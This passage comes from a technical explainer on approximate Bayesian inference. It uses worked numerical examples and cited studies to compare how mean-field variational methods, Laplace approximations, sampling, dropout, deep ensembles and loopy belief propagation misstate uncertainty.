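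Odgers and colleagues tested this case with 2 and 1,024 weights. With 1,024, the mean-field predictions were almost indistinguishable from the prior's, and they had a far worse log score than predictions that used only the most probable set of weights and ignored uncertainty about them. The researchers then fitted a curve as a weighted sum of 16 or 1,024 bumps. The exact predictions barely changed between the two, but the mean-field intervals were about right with 16 bumps and much too wide with 1,024.

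They also used several standard regression datasets, with 500 bumps and 15 random splits of each. To create unusual test cases, they sorted the data by one feature and held out one end. They then found the multiplier for the fitted variances that brought the predictions closest to the exact ones. For the training data and ordinary test data, this multiplier was below 1 on every dataset and by every measure of closeness. For the unusual cases, it was always higher and often above 1. The need to shrink the variances on ordinary data may partly explain the cold posterior effect, in which artificially sharpened posteriors predict better.

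The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on the same simple curve, and the one with 512 neurons per layer had much wider intervals than the one with 16. But they had no exact posterior to compare the intervals with, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

Good calibration on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence of how a mean-field model will behave on unusual inputs. An engineer running rank or coverage tests should include predictions for both kinds of input as well as the individual weights.

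### What a factorised distribution can get right

An obvious remedy is to choose larger variances. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that any such choice involves a trade-off. They consider three measures of uncertainty:

- The marginal variances describe the uncertainty about each unknown on its own.
- The marginal precisions are the diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. For a Gaussian, each is the reciprocal of the variance that one unknown would have if all the others were known.
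- The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix. For Gaussians, matching it is equivalent to matching the entropy, a measure of how spread out the whole distribution is.

If the unknowns are correlated, a factorised distribution can match at most one of the three. The theorem holds even if neither distribution is Gaussian, and no matter how the engineer chose the approximation.

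The conflict between variances and precisions follows from the law of total variance. The variance of one unknown is its average variance once the others are known, plus the variance of the estimate based on them. For the two parts, this is 1 = 0.19 + 0.81. A factorised distribution has no second term because it treats the unknowns as independent, so it can match the total variance of 1 or the conditional variance of 0.19, but not both. The conflict with entropy arises because correlation confines the distribution to a smaller region. The exact covariance determinant is 0.19, compared with 1 for two independent unknowns with variances of 1.

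### How the choice of divergence sets the error

The simpler distribution can't match the posterior in every respect, and the measure of closeness determines what it gets wrong. Reverse KL matches the precisions, while forward KL, the average of ln(p/q) over draws from p, matches the variances. The Rényi divergences, a family between the two, include one that matches the entropy. Score-based divergences compare the slopes of the log densities instead of the densities. The table shows the results of applying all of these to the two parts, whose exact variances are each 1 and precisions each 5.26, with a covariance determinant of 0.19.

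| Divergence minimised | Fitted variance | Precision | Determinant | Exact probability inside a 95% interval for one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse score-based | 0.10 | 9.53 | 0.011 | 47% |
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 | 61% |
| Rényi, halfway | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 | 80% |
| Forward KL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Forward score-based | 1.81 | 0.55 | 3.28 | 99% |

Margossian and colleagues prove that the fitted variances follow this order for every correlated Gaussian posterior. They also show that the score-based divergences can produce variances that collapse to zero or grow without limit.

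None of these choices predicts both weighings correctly. Forward KL gives the right interval for each part, but it gives both the sum and the difference a variance of 2, when the exact values are 0.20 and 3.80. Every row of the table gives the sum and the difference the same variance, because only a correlation can make them differ and the fitted distributions have none.

Individual intervals can also be wrong even when the reverse KL divergence is small. Suppose 1,000 unknowns each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The best mean-field fit has a divergence of about 3, or 0.003 per unknown, but it halves every variance, so each 95% interval contains only 83% of the exact probability.

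The two directions of KL differ most when the posterior has several peaks. Suppose it has two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineer fits a single bell curve. Reverse KL heavily penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none, so the best fit covers one peak and misses the other. Forward KL heavily penalises missing regions where the posterior has substantial probability, so its best fit is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 5.1. This curve covers both peaks but is highest where the posterior is close to zero.

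Most variational methods use reverse KL because it needs only averages over q, which the engineer can compute. Forward KL needs averages over the exact posterior, which she can't compute. Expectation propagation avoids this by using forward KL on small parts of the problem. It approximates each data point's contribution with a simple function. To update one of these functions, it combines that data point's exact contribution with the simple functions for all the others, then chooses the new function so that the overall approximation matches the mean and variance of the result. It repeats this for each data point until the functions stop changing. Solving the small problems well doesn't guarantee the smallest forward KL divergence for the whole posterior, and the updates sometimes fail to converge.

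### Neural networks that are too certain between clusters

Neural networks add a further difficulty, because engineers usually care about the network's predictions but choose a simple family of distributions for its weights. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) studies how this choice affects uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of training data, where a sensible model should be more uncertain than at the clusters.

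"On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks" examines two approximations, a mean-field Gaussian over the weights and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off neurons at prediction time and uses the spread of the resulting predictions to measure uncertainty. The paper's theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, where each hidden neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

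With dropout that never drops the inputs, the variance at any point between two others is at most the larger of their variances. With a mean-field Gaussian, the variance is at most the sum of the two, though this limit holds only along certain lines, such as those through the origin. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, it can't exceed 0.1 between them with dropout or about 0.14 with mean-field inference. Better training can't raise these limits, because they apply to every distribution in the two families.

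The limits arise because both methods treat the output weights as independent. For fixed first-layer weights, the variance of the prediction is then a sum of squared neuron outputs, each multiplied by the variance of its output weight, plus a constant. Each squared output is a convex function of the input, so neither it nor the sum can have a hump between two low points. Correlated weights could add negative terms that make a hump possible.

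Foong and colleagues tested whether exact inference has the same fault by comparing the approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampling method, and with exact inference in an infinitely wide version of the network. These two references agreed closely. Both were much less certain between the clusters of data than at them, whereas mean-field inference and dropout were equally confident in both places.

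Deeper networks don't have the same limits. Foong and colleagues prove that, with two hidden layers, both families can approximate any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. But training didn't produce the right patterns. They calculated an overconfidence ratio, the standard deviation from the infinitely wide network divided by the approximation's, at 300 points along a line through both clusters. Both approximations were often overconfident by about a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and adding layers didn't fix this. If the standard deviation is ten times too small, a 95% interval holds only about 16% of the exact probability. Even when training started from a distribution with the right shape, the approximation moved away from it, so the objective caused at least part of the problem.

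The researchers then tested the methods on ship-engine data with 14 inputs and 11,934 cases. Each method started with five labelled cases and then, 50 times, requested the label of the case it was most uncertain about. With exact inference in the infinitely wide version of a one-layer network, choosing cases this way gave a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for choosing at random. With mean-field inference, it raised the error from 0.15 with random choice to 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average. With dropout, the error rose from 0.22 to 0.69. The mean-field method had selected no cases from the clusters closest to the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty was barely better than choosing at random.

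These tests used small networks and regression problems, and the only reference for networks with more than two hidden layers was the infinitely wide version. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that the mean-field assumption becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper, partly because deep mean-field networks classify images well. That result is compatible with Foong and colleagues' findings, since a network can classify ordinary images well and still be overconfident between clusters of data.

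### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation doesn't minimise a divergence. The engineer finds the highest point of the posterior, θ̂, and measures how sharply the log density curves there. She then uses the bell curve with the same peak and curvature:

ln p(θ | data) ≈ ln p(θ̂ | data) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the negative matrix of second derivatives of the log density at the peak, and the inverse of H is the covariance matrix of the approximation. If the posterior is Gaussian, the approximation is exact. For the two parts, it gives the correct variances of 0.20 for the sum and 3.80 for the difference.

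For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so many programs keep only its diagonal. For the two parts, the diagonal gives variances of 0.19, the same as mean-field inference. The limits that Foong and colleagues proved for mean-field Gaussians also apply to the diagonal Laplace approximation in one-layer networks. They note that MacKay observed in 1992 that the Laplace approximation needed the full matrix to show more uncertainty away from the data.

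Even with the full matrix, the Laplace approximation is inaccurate when the posterior isn't bell-shaped. Suppose a machine succeeds in nine of ten trials and the prior for its success rate is flat. The posterior peaks at 0.9, where the curvature gives a standard deviation of 0.095. The approximation's 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, and the approximation puts about 15% of its probability on impossible rates above 1. It gives a 1.8% chance that the success rate is below 0.7, while the exact posterior gives 11%.

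The result also depends on the scale used for the approximation. If the engineer approximates the log-odds of success and converts the result back, the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.96, compared with 0.59 to 0.98 for the exact posterior. This approximation can't produce rates below 0 or above 1, and it gives a 16% chance of a rate below 0.7, which is too high but much closer to the exact value. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the posterior is nearly bell-shaped and the choice of scale hardly matters.

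More seriously, the Laplace approximation centres on the highest peak, which may contain little of the probability. Suppose a narrow peak with a standard deviation of 0.01 holds 10% of the posterior, and a broad one with a standard deviation of 1 holds the rest. The narrow peak is about 11 times as high, so the approximation has a standard deviation of 0.01. Minimising reverse KL would select the broad peak in this case, because the divergence depends on how much probability each peak holds.

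### Repairs that refit the model

If the model is small, the engineer can fit a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which takes about 500,000 numbers for 1,000 unknowns. For larger models, two recent proposals keep the mean-field method but run it many times.

*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) resamples the original data as in the bootstrap, fits a mean-field distribution to each new dataset and averages the fitted distributions. Each fit leaves out correlations between unknowns, but if two unknowns are correlated in the exact posterior, their fitted means tend to move together across datasets, so the average recovers the correlation.

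With a correct model and enough data, the covariance of the bagged posterior provably approaches the sum of the exact and mean-field covariances. If a large dataset had produced the posterior of the two parts, the bagged variances would be 1.19 and the covariance −0.9, so the interval for one part would be slightly too wide. The variance of the difference would be 4.18, close to the exact 3.80. The variance of the sum would be 0.58, which is further from the exact 0.20 than the mean-field value of 0.38. Bagging thus protects against overconfidence but increases the underconfidence on familiar inputs.

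To remove the excess, Fan and colleagues suggest halving the bagged variances and leaving the covariances unchanged. This assumes that the exact and mean-field variances are equal, which is false when the unknowns are correlated. For the two parts, halving gives variances of 0.595 with a covariance of −0.9, so the sum would have a negative variance. In their example, with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected variance would be 0.875 instead of 1, an error that is easy to miss. Subtracting the mean-field variances from the bagged ones would give the correct variance in both cases.

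Bagging also helps when the model is wrong. For the thermometer whose noise had twice the assumed standard deviation, bagging raises the posterior standard deviation after 100 readings from 0.1 to 0.22. The typical error is 0.2, so a 95% interval now covers the true offset about 97% of the time. Fan and colleagues also give a formula for adjusting the size of the resampled datasets. Here the formula yields 125 readings per dataset, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.2.

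Their evidence for neural networks is modest. In six regression tests with heavier-tailed noise than the model assumed, bagging raised the coverage of 95% prediction intervals from 92.9–93.8% to 94.6–95.7%. They measured coverage on the data used for fitting, and most of the width of such intervals usually comes from noise, so the tests provide little information about uncertainty in the weights. Bagging requires one fit per resampled dataset, and the fits can run in parallel. Ten fits were enough for these tests, and about 30 for a simple model with two unknowns.

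Liu and Li (2025), in *Bend to Mend*, raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 to reduce its weight, and choose the power by its effect on coverage. They split the data in half and treat the estimate from the first half as the truth. They then resample the second half many times, refit the model to each resample, and record how often the 95% interval contains that estimate. They repeat this for a grid of powers and choose the one whose coverage is closest to 95%.

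In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 data points, the method brought coverage close to 95%, while coverage from standard mean-field intervals was well below that. Liu and Li also analysed 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which fall into two clusters. The method widened the interval for the share of eruptions in the larger cluster from 0.584–0.698 to 0.538–0.726. Nobody knows the true share, so the wider interval isn't itself evidence of better coverage.

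For the geyser, the powers for different quantities ranged from 1, which changes nothing, to 0.124. The method therefore produces a set of separately corrected intervals rather than one corrected posterior. Because it can only flatten the likelihood, it can't narrow an interval that is too wide. With a large dataset, the two parts would need a power of 0.19 for each deviation, 0.1 for the difference and 1.9 for the sum, but the method doesn't allow powers above 1.

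The chosen power can also depend on how the data happen to be split, because the estimate from the first half is about as uncertain as the estimates from the second. Liu and Li acknowledge that splitting adds variance in small samples. More data may not remove the problem, because the estimate's error and the intervals' width shrink at the same rate.

The method also takes much more computation than bagging. A grid of 100 powers with 100 refits each requires 10,000 fits. At 4.5 seconds per fit, the time that Liu and Li report for 3,000 data points, this would take about 12.5 hours on one processor. The engineer can run the fits in parallel and reuse the stored results for any other quantity in the same model.

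## Sampling and ensembles for neural networks

Bagging averages many fitted distributions, but an engineer can also collect individual networks with different weights, average their predictions and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If four networks give a scan a 98%, 97%, 95% and 30% chance of showing a tumour, the average is 80%. If the networks are independent draws from the exact posterior over the weights, the average approaches the exact prediction as the number of networks grows. Practical methods only approximate such draws, so their networks disagree too much or too little.

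### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Foong and colleagues used as a reference, treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. For each draw, the program gives the ball a random push and uses the gradient of the log posterior to follow its motion for many small steps. The ball's energy is its height, −ln p(θ | data), plus half its squared speed. This energy would stay constant if the steps were infinitely small. The program accepts the new weights with probability min(1, e^(−ΔE)), where ΔE is the increase in energy, and otherwise repeats the old ones. This corrects the error from the finite steps, so a long enough chain of draws represents the exact posterior.

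Sampling is approximate in practice because real chains are finite. In the earlier example, where the posterior has equal peaks at −5 and 5, a chain that never leaves one peak gives a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5.1. Chains that are too short therefore tend to make predictions overconfident.

### Stochastic-gradient sampling

Each of HMC's small steps needs a gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient samplers estimate it from a small random batch of examples instead. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the update

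θ ← θ + (ε/2) × (estimated gradient of the log posterior) + √ε × z

where ε is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. Without z, this would be ordinary training, and the weights would settle near a peak. With it, they keep wandering around the posterior. The method skips the accept-or-reject step, which would again need all the data.

The error in the gradient estimate adds unplanned noise, which Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) compare to an extra source of heat in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* If a single unknown has a bell-curve posterior with variance 1, the draws have a variance of (1 + εs²/4)/(1 − ε/4), where ε is the step size and s² is the variance of the gradient error. If s² is 20, a step size of 0.1 gives a variance of 1.54, and a step size of 0.01 gives 1.05. But the smaller step size needs about ten times as many steps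 to explore the posterior as thoroughly, which raises the risk that the chain will be too short.

### Dropout at prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons at prediction time, needs only one trained network. Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that it approximates Bayesian inference.

Dropout approximates the posterior with a narrow family of distributions around a single solution, and the dropout rate largely sets their width. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 0.1 to an output of 10. If the program keeps each neuron with probability k and divides the contributions of those it keeps by k, the variance of the output is 100 × 0.1² × (1 − k)/k. Dropping 10% of the neurons gives a standard deviation of 0.33, and dropping half gives 1. If the fitted contributions stay the same, the spread is the same after a million training examples as after a hundred, whereas in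 a simple model the exact posterior would become about 100 times narrower. Dropout's spread can therefore be too wide where data are plentiful, and Foong and colleagues found that it is often too narrow between clusters of data.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is several copies of a network, each trained from its own random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised the method in 2017. The copies usually end up at different peaks of the posterior, but each contributes only one point, so the ensemble leaves out the uncertainty within each peak. It also weights peaks by how often training reaches them rather than by how much probability they hold.

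For the posterior with peaks at −5 and 5, a large ensemble that found both equally often would have a standard deviation of 5.0, slightly below the exact 5.1 because it misses the width of the peaks. The spread is unreliable when the ensemble has few members. With five, there is a 6% chance that all of them land on the same peak and show no disagreement. If the posterior had only one peak, every member would land on it, and the ensemble would miss all the uncertainty.

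### A reference run of 60 million passes

Researchers had mostly judged these methods by their predictions, without knowing what the exact posterior would have predicted. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced a reference by running HMC at a scale too large for practical use. In their main test, they trained a 20-layer network on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 512 of Google's TPU chips.

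Each draw took 70,248 steps and about an hour. The experiment used three chains, discarding the first 50 draws of each and keeping the next 240, for a total of 720. The whole run took as much computing as 60 million passes through the training data in ordinary training, compared with 25,000 passes for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

Izmailov and colleagues then compared the methods that need less computation with the reference, using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and the reference give the same most likely class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. If one gives two classes 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 80% and 20%, the total variation for that image is 0.10. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two to show how much the reference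 itself varies.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
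| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Izmailov and colleagues write that the deep ensemble had a smaller total variation than SGLD and plain stochastic-gradient HMC, but their measurements show that it was slightly larger. The differences among these three methods are small, but the gap to mean-field inference is clearer. This supports their broader point that deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, can approximate Bayesian predictions better than a standard Bayesian method.

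### Close to the posterior but less well calibrated

The methods ranked differently on calibration. The single network was very overconfident, and all the other methods, including HMC, were underconfident. Deep ensembles and mean-field inference were the best calibrated. SGLD and a variant of stochastic-gradient HMC had calibration curves closer to HMC's, so they reproduced more of its underconfidence.

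Matching the posterior and being calibrated are therefore separate goals. Exact inference is calibrated on average only if the data come from the assumed model, and photographs do not come from a neural network with random Gaussian weights. Suppose the exact posterior assigns its answers 80% probability on some group of images, and 85% of them are right. An approximation that is five points more confident than the posterior will then be perfectly calibrated on those images. Something like this probably happened here, because the deep ensemble and mean-field inference both made more confident predictions than HMC.

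An engineer who wants good probabilities on images like the training data should choose a method by its calibration and a proper score, and may well prefer one that approximates the posterior less closely. But when good calibration comes from errors that cancel, there is little reason to expect it on other data. A closer approximation doesn't guarantee robustness either. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, HMC, the closest approximation of the three methods tested, had an accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 78.8% for SGLD.

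### Doubts about the reference

Even 60 million passes may not have been enough for the chains to converge. Izmailov and colleagues checked them with R̂, which compares the variance of the pooled draws with the variance within each chain and is close to 1 if all the chains cover the same region. For the predicted probabilities, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a collection of film reviews. For some weights it was very large, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space.

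Networks with different weights can make the same predictions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, so a layer of 16 neurons has about 20 trillion equivalent arrangements, and a chain doesn't have to visit them all. The remaining 9% of the predictions are harder to dismiss. Comparing chains also cannot reveal a region that all of them missed.

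Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) report in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that Sharma and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether the chains had fully explored the posterior. Simulation-based calibration could test the sampler, but that would take hundreds of runs this size. The run is still the best reference available for a network of this kind, but differences as small as those between SGLD and the deep ensemble are weak evidence.

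### The cold posterior effect

A year before this experiment, Wenzel and colleagues had reported that Bayesian neural networks predict better if one deliberately distorts the posterior. They raised it to a power:

p_T(θ) ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. At T = 1/4, the data count four times, and a bell-shaped posterior has half its usual standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the best temperatures were below 1/10, and predictions remained good even at 1/10,000. At T = 1, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. The Brier score and ECE also improved at low temperatures.

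This is awkward for Bayesian theory, because T = 1 should predict best on average if the model is right and the computation exact. Wenzel and colleagues looked for the fault in three places:

- **The sampler.** On small networks with artificial data from a known model, their method agreed with HMC, and T = 1 was best. That check used full gradients, so it did not test the noise from small batches. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, T < 1 was best at every batch size from 32 to 256.
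- **The likelihood.** Common training tricks, such as adding shifted and mirrored copies of each image (data augmentation), break the rule that each example counts once. Cold posteriors still did better without such tricks, but Wenzel and colleagues call the experiment slightly inconclusive.
- **The prior.** Networks with random weights from their prior tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes, which is an absurd belief about photographs. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, though.

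Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. The explanation is plausible because a mirrored photograph carries some new information, but the usual likelihood counts the original and all its copies as one example. If the copies make each image worth five examples, T = 1/5 roughly restores the right weight.

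Augmentation cannot fully explain the effect, because Wenzel and colleagues also found it on film reviews, where they used no augmentation. With the same type of network, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log score, although slightly lower temperatures improved the ECE. The two groups used different priors and samplers, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

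In 2020, Aitchison proposed another explanation, based on how people build datasets. If they keep only images that several labellers classify the same way, each label is more reliable than the model assumes. When three labellers must agree, the label's probability enters the likelihood three times, which corresponds to a likelihood temperature of 1/3. Noci and colleagues showed in 2021 that careful selection, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone. Mean-field inference may be another cause, since Odgers and colleagues found that it can be too uncertain on familiar inputs.

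The effect is therefore not a general failure of Bayesian inference in neural networks. If the best temperature is well below 1, an engineer can infer that her model or her computation gives the data too little weight, but she can't tell which. She can still choose the temperature using a proper scoring rule on held-out data, as long as she doesn't call the result the exact posterior.

### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

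Newer methods combine ensembles with sampling. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, first train a deep ensemble and then start a sampling chain from each member. Each chain moves through the space of network weights at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. They omit the accept-or-reject test and instead keep the steps small enough that the energy barely changes. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, 50,000 of them for warm-up and tuning.

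On each of six small regression datasets, this method gave a better log score than the deep ensemble. It was also up to nine times as fast as a similar method based on HMC. Sommer and colleagues put the total time at about twice that of the deep ensemble alone, but their measurements range from about two to five times. They don't show whether the deep ensemble would have caught up if they had spent the extra time training more members.

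The 2025 method needs gradients over the full dataset. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapted it to small batches by using the error in the gradient estimate in place of deliberate noise. They proved that this works in the limit of small steps if the noise is equally strong in all directions, and that uneven noise shifts the distribution being sampled. In a test with ten unknowns, uneven noise raised their measure of squared bias from 0.003 to 0.245, and rescaling each direction by its estimated noise reduced it to 0.038. Larger networks also needed a safeguard that rejects steps with unusually large energy changes.

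With an 11-million-weight network on CIFAR-10, the new method reduced the Brier score, summed over the ten classes, to 0.126, from 0.155 for a deep ensemble. An older stochastic-gradient sampler with a cyclical step size also reached 0.126. On a different image task with 22 million weights, the new method did best, scoring 0.311 against 0.333 for the older sampler and 0.337 for the deep ensemble. Sommer and colleagues do not report calibration error for these networks, so the gains may come from better resolution rather than better calibration. The networks are also tiny compared with large language models.

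### When plain ensembles win

A deep ensemble ignores the uncertainty around each member's weights, so adding that uncertainty should help. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two image datasets, a sentiment dataset and a dataset of molecular properties. They trained each network 30 times and added the uncertainty in three ways. The first fits a bell curve to the weights visited during further training, the second applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer, and the third reshapes that Laplace approximation into a more flexible distribution.

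For single networks, all three usually improved the log score. But with 10 or 20 members, the plain ensemble had the best average rank for both log score and ECE. Drawing more samples didn't bring the Bayesian versions up to its level. On the image datasets, shrinking the added uncertainty nearly always improved their log scores. The Bayesian versions were still very slightly better at detecting inputs from a different dataset.

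One reason may be that Jordahn and colleagues tuned each member separately. Wu and Gales observed in 2021 that an ensemble of calibrated members can be underconfident. For example, suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two independent, calibrated sensors each raise it to 80%. Together they justify a forecast of 94%, but the average of their forecasts is 80%. Adding uncertainty to every member makes the underconfidence worse.

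These results don't contradict the gains from microcanonical sampling, because Jordahn and colleagues used cruder approximations and didn't test that sampler. For an engineer who can store only one or two networks, a last-layer Laplace approximation is an improvement that takes little extra computation. With room for ten or more, a plain ensemble is simpler and was usually better calibrated.

### Weather forecasting

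Weather services have used ensembles for decades, because a small error in today's measurements can grow into a large error in next week's forecast. They run many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and estimate the uncertainty from how much the results differ. AI models are now used this way too, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI ensemble operationally since July 2025.

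Forecasters check such ensembles with the spread-to-error ratio. The spread is the square root of the average variance among the members, and the error is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble's mean. For M members,

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / error

The first factor corrects for the chance error in an average of M members. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the ratio is 1. Suppose 50 members have a spread of 1.5 °C and their mean has an error of 2.0 °C. The ratio is then 0.76, so the ensemble is overconfident, and a 95% interval based on the spread would contain the actual temperature about 86% of the time.

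GenCast, a model from Google DeepMind, produces each ensemble member by gradually turning fresh random noise into a weather forecast. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that its spread-skill ratios were generally close to 1. Its members all come from one trained network, so their spread represents uncertainty about the weather, not about the network's weights. FGN, a 2025 model from the same company, represents both kinds of uncertainty by combining several separately trained networks and randomly perturbing each one.

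A ratio of 1 doesn't make a forecast useful. In a stable climate, fifty temperatures from the same date in past years would also have a ratio of about 1, much as the almanac forecaster is calibrated. Errors in the spread can also cancel in the overall ratio. If calm and stormy days are equally common, and the spread is 2 °C and the error 1 °C on calm days but the spread is 1 °C and the error 2 °C on stormy days, the overall ratio is 1. Yet on stormy days the 95% intervals contain the actual temperature only two-thirds of the time.

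## Approximations that count evidence more than once

A program can become overconfident if it counts the same evidence repeatedly, as if it were new each time. Suppose a field has an even chance of carrying a crop disease, and a test is four times as likely to be positive in a diseased field as in a healthy one. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by this likelihood ratio of 4, which gives a probability of 0.80. A program that counts the result twice multiplies the odds by 16 and gives 0.94. Counting it three times gives 0.985, and ten times gives 0.999999.

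The model of the two pump alarms counted the same evidence twice because it treated one sensor as two. A program can also count evidence more than once when its model is correct, because of how it passes information around or summarises it.

### Treating related observations as independent

Double counting is often only partial. Suppose an engineer averages 100 readings, each with variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because one operator took them all. The variance of the mean of n readings with pairwise correlation ρ is

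(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here the variance of the mean is 0.109σ², so her 100 readings estimate the mean about as precisely as nine independent ones would. If she treats the readings as independent, she calculates a variance of 0.01σ² and understates the standard error by a factor of about 3.3. Her 95% intervals then contain the true mean only 45% of the time.

Collecting more data makes this worse. The true variance can't fall below 0.1σ², but the variance she calculates keeps shrinking, so with 10,000 readings she understates the standard error by a factor of about 32.

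### Belief propagation on a tree

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, calculates each variable's probability by passing messages between neighbouring variables. Suppose fields A, B and C lie in a row, each has an even chance of disease, and neighbouring fields have the same status 90% of the time. Only A has been tested, and the result was positive.

1. The test gives A a probability of 0.80. A's message to B is what this implies for B, which is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74.
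2. B has no test of its own, so its message to C is 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.69.
3. C has no other evidence, so its message to B is a neutral 0.5, and so is B's message to A.
4. Each field multiplies the odds from its own test by the odds in the messages it received. The results are 0.80 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.69 for C, all of them exact.

In general, the message from variable i to its neighbour j is

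m(i→j)(xⱼ) ∝ Σ over xᵢ of ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) × ψᵢ(xᵢ) × Π over k ≠ j of m(k→i)(xᵢ)

where ψᵢ holds the prior and evidence for i, ψᵢⱼ describes the link between i and j, and k runs over the other neighbours of i. The product leaves out the message that j sent to i. As Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, explain, this omission prevents a message from bouncing straight back and counting twice. On a tree, evidence has no other way to return, so belief propagation is exact.

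### What happens on a loop

Suppose C also borders A, and each of the three links gives a weight of 0.9 to agreement and 0.1 to disagreement. The exact probability for A is still 0.80, because the links make neither status more likely and the only test is A's own. But A's message to B travels on to C and back to A, where the approximation counts it as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Another copy arrives from the opposite direction. After one lap, A's probability has risen to 0.93. The stronger messages then go round again, and the probabilities settle at 0.96 for A and 0.94 for B, compared with exact values of 0.80 and 0.79.

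The error depends on how much the evidence weakens as it passes around the loop. If the links give agreement a weight of only 0.6, A ends up at 0.803, which is almost right. *Loop Corrections for Approximate Inference on Factor Graphs* (Mooij and Kappen, 2007) likewise describes belief propagation as often surprisingly accurate on networks with loops, but prone to large errors when the loops have a strong influence.

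For a network with a single loop, earlier theory shows that slower convergence goes with larger errors, and that the estimates for yes-or-no variables in the loop fall on the correct side of 50%. A farmer can therefore use the estimate to tell whether field A is more likely diseased than healthy, but not to weigh the cost of treatment against a 4% chance that the field is healthy.

### Where belief propagation worked and where it oscillated

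Engineers used belief propagation on networks with loops anyway, most famously to decode turbo codes, which correct errors in transmitted data. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, tested it on other problems by comparing it with exact inference on four networks. On three of them, the messages always converged, after 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the probabilities were close to the exact ones. These three were a layered network like those used in image analysis, a small artificial network of diseases and symptoms, and ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care.

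The fourth was QMR-DT, a medical network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Murphy and colleagues tested belief propagation on the four patient cases for which exact answers were available, and it converged on none of them. The probabilities of nearly all the diseases alternated between two very different values. Averaging the two gave very poor results, because the exact answer was usually not near the middle and sometimes lay outside the range. Mixing each new message with the previous one made convergence more likely, but several of the resulting probabilities were badly wrong.

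In QMR-DT, a typical disease has a prior probability of about one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random values between 0 and 1, all four cases converged to accurate answers. When they gave the small artificial network low priors, it began to oscillate too, so the size of QMR-DT was not the cause of its oscillation.

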